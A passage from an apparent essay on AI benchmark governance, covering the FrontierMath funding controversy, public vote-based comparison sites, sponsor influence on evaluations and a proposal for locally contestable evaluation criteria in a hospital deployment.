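One example is FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. OpenAI paid for its creation, and the public learned of this only when the company announced its o3 model with a high score on the test. The agreement not to train the model on the questions was only verbal. Outsiders had no good way to check whether OpenAI had cheated, though none of this shows that it did.

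Inviting more people to take part may not be enough. Branford and Kraft discuss public websites where volunteers vote for the better of two AI answers. Companies use the votes to improve their products, but the volunteers have no say in what the vote is about. The same could happen with the methods in this section. Sponsors of FRAME can't control its methods, analysis or decisions to publish, according to Schwartz and Waters, but they can choose which questions to pay for, so patients' groups with no money may never get their questions tested.

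Branford and Kraft rely on examples and earlier research, and they don't measure how much harm benchmarks cause. Abandoning shared tests could also help the most powerful companies, because buyers would have little except advertising to help them compare products. They recommend the more moderate step of running local evaluations regularly and letting the people affected dispute the criteria as well as supply data. They want regulators to provide the places and the means for this.

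The hospital could follow that advice on a small scale. Nurses and patients' representatives would help write the list of results that would stop deployment, and either group could demand a new review after launch. To decide whether to demand one, they would need to know how the tool performs for different patients, so the hospital would have to publish results for each patient group as well as the average.
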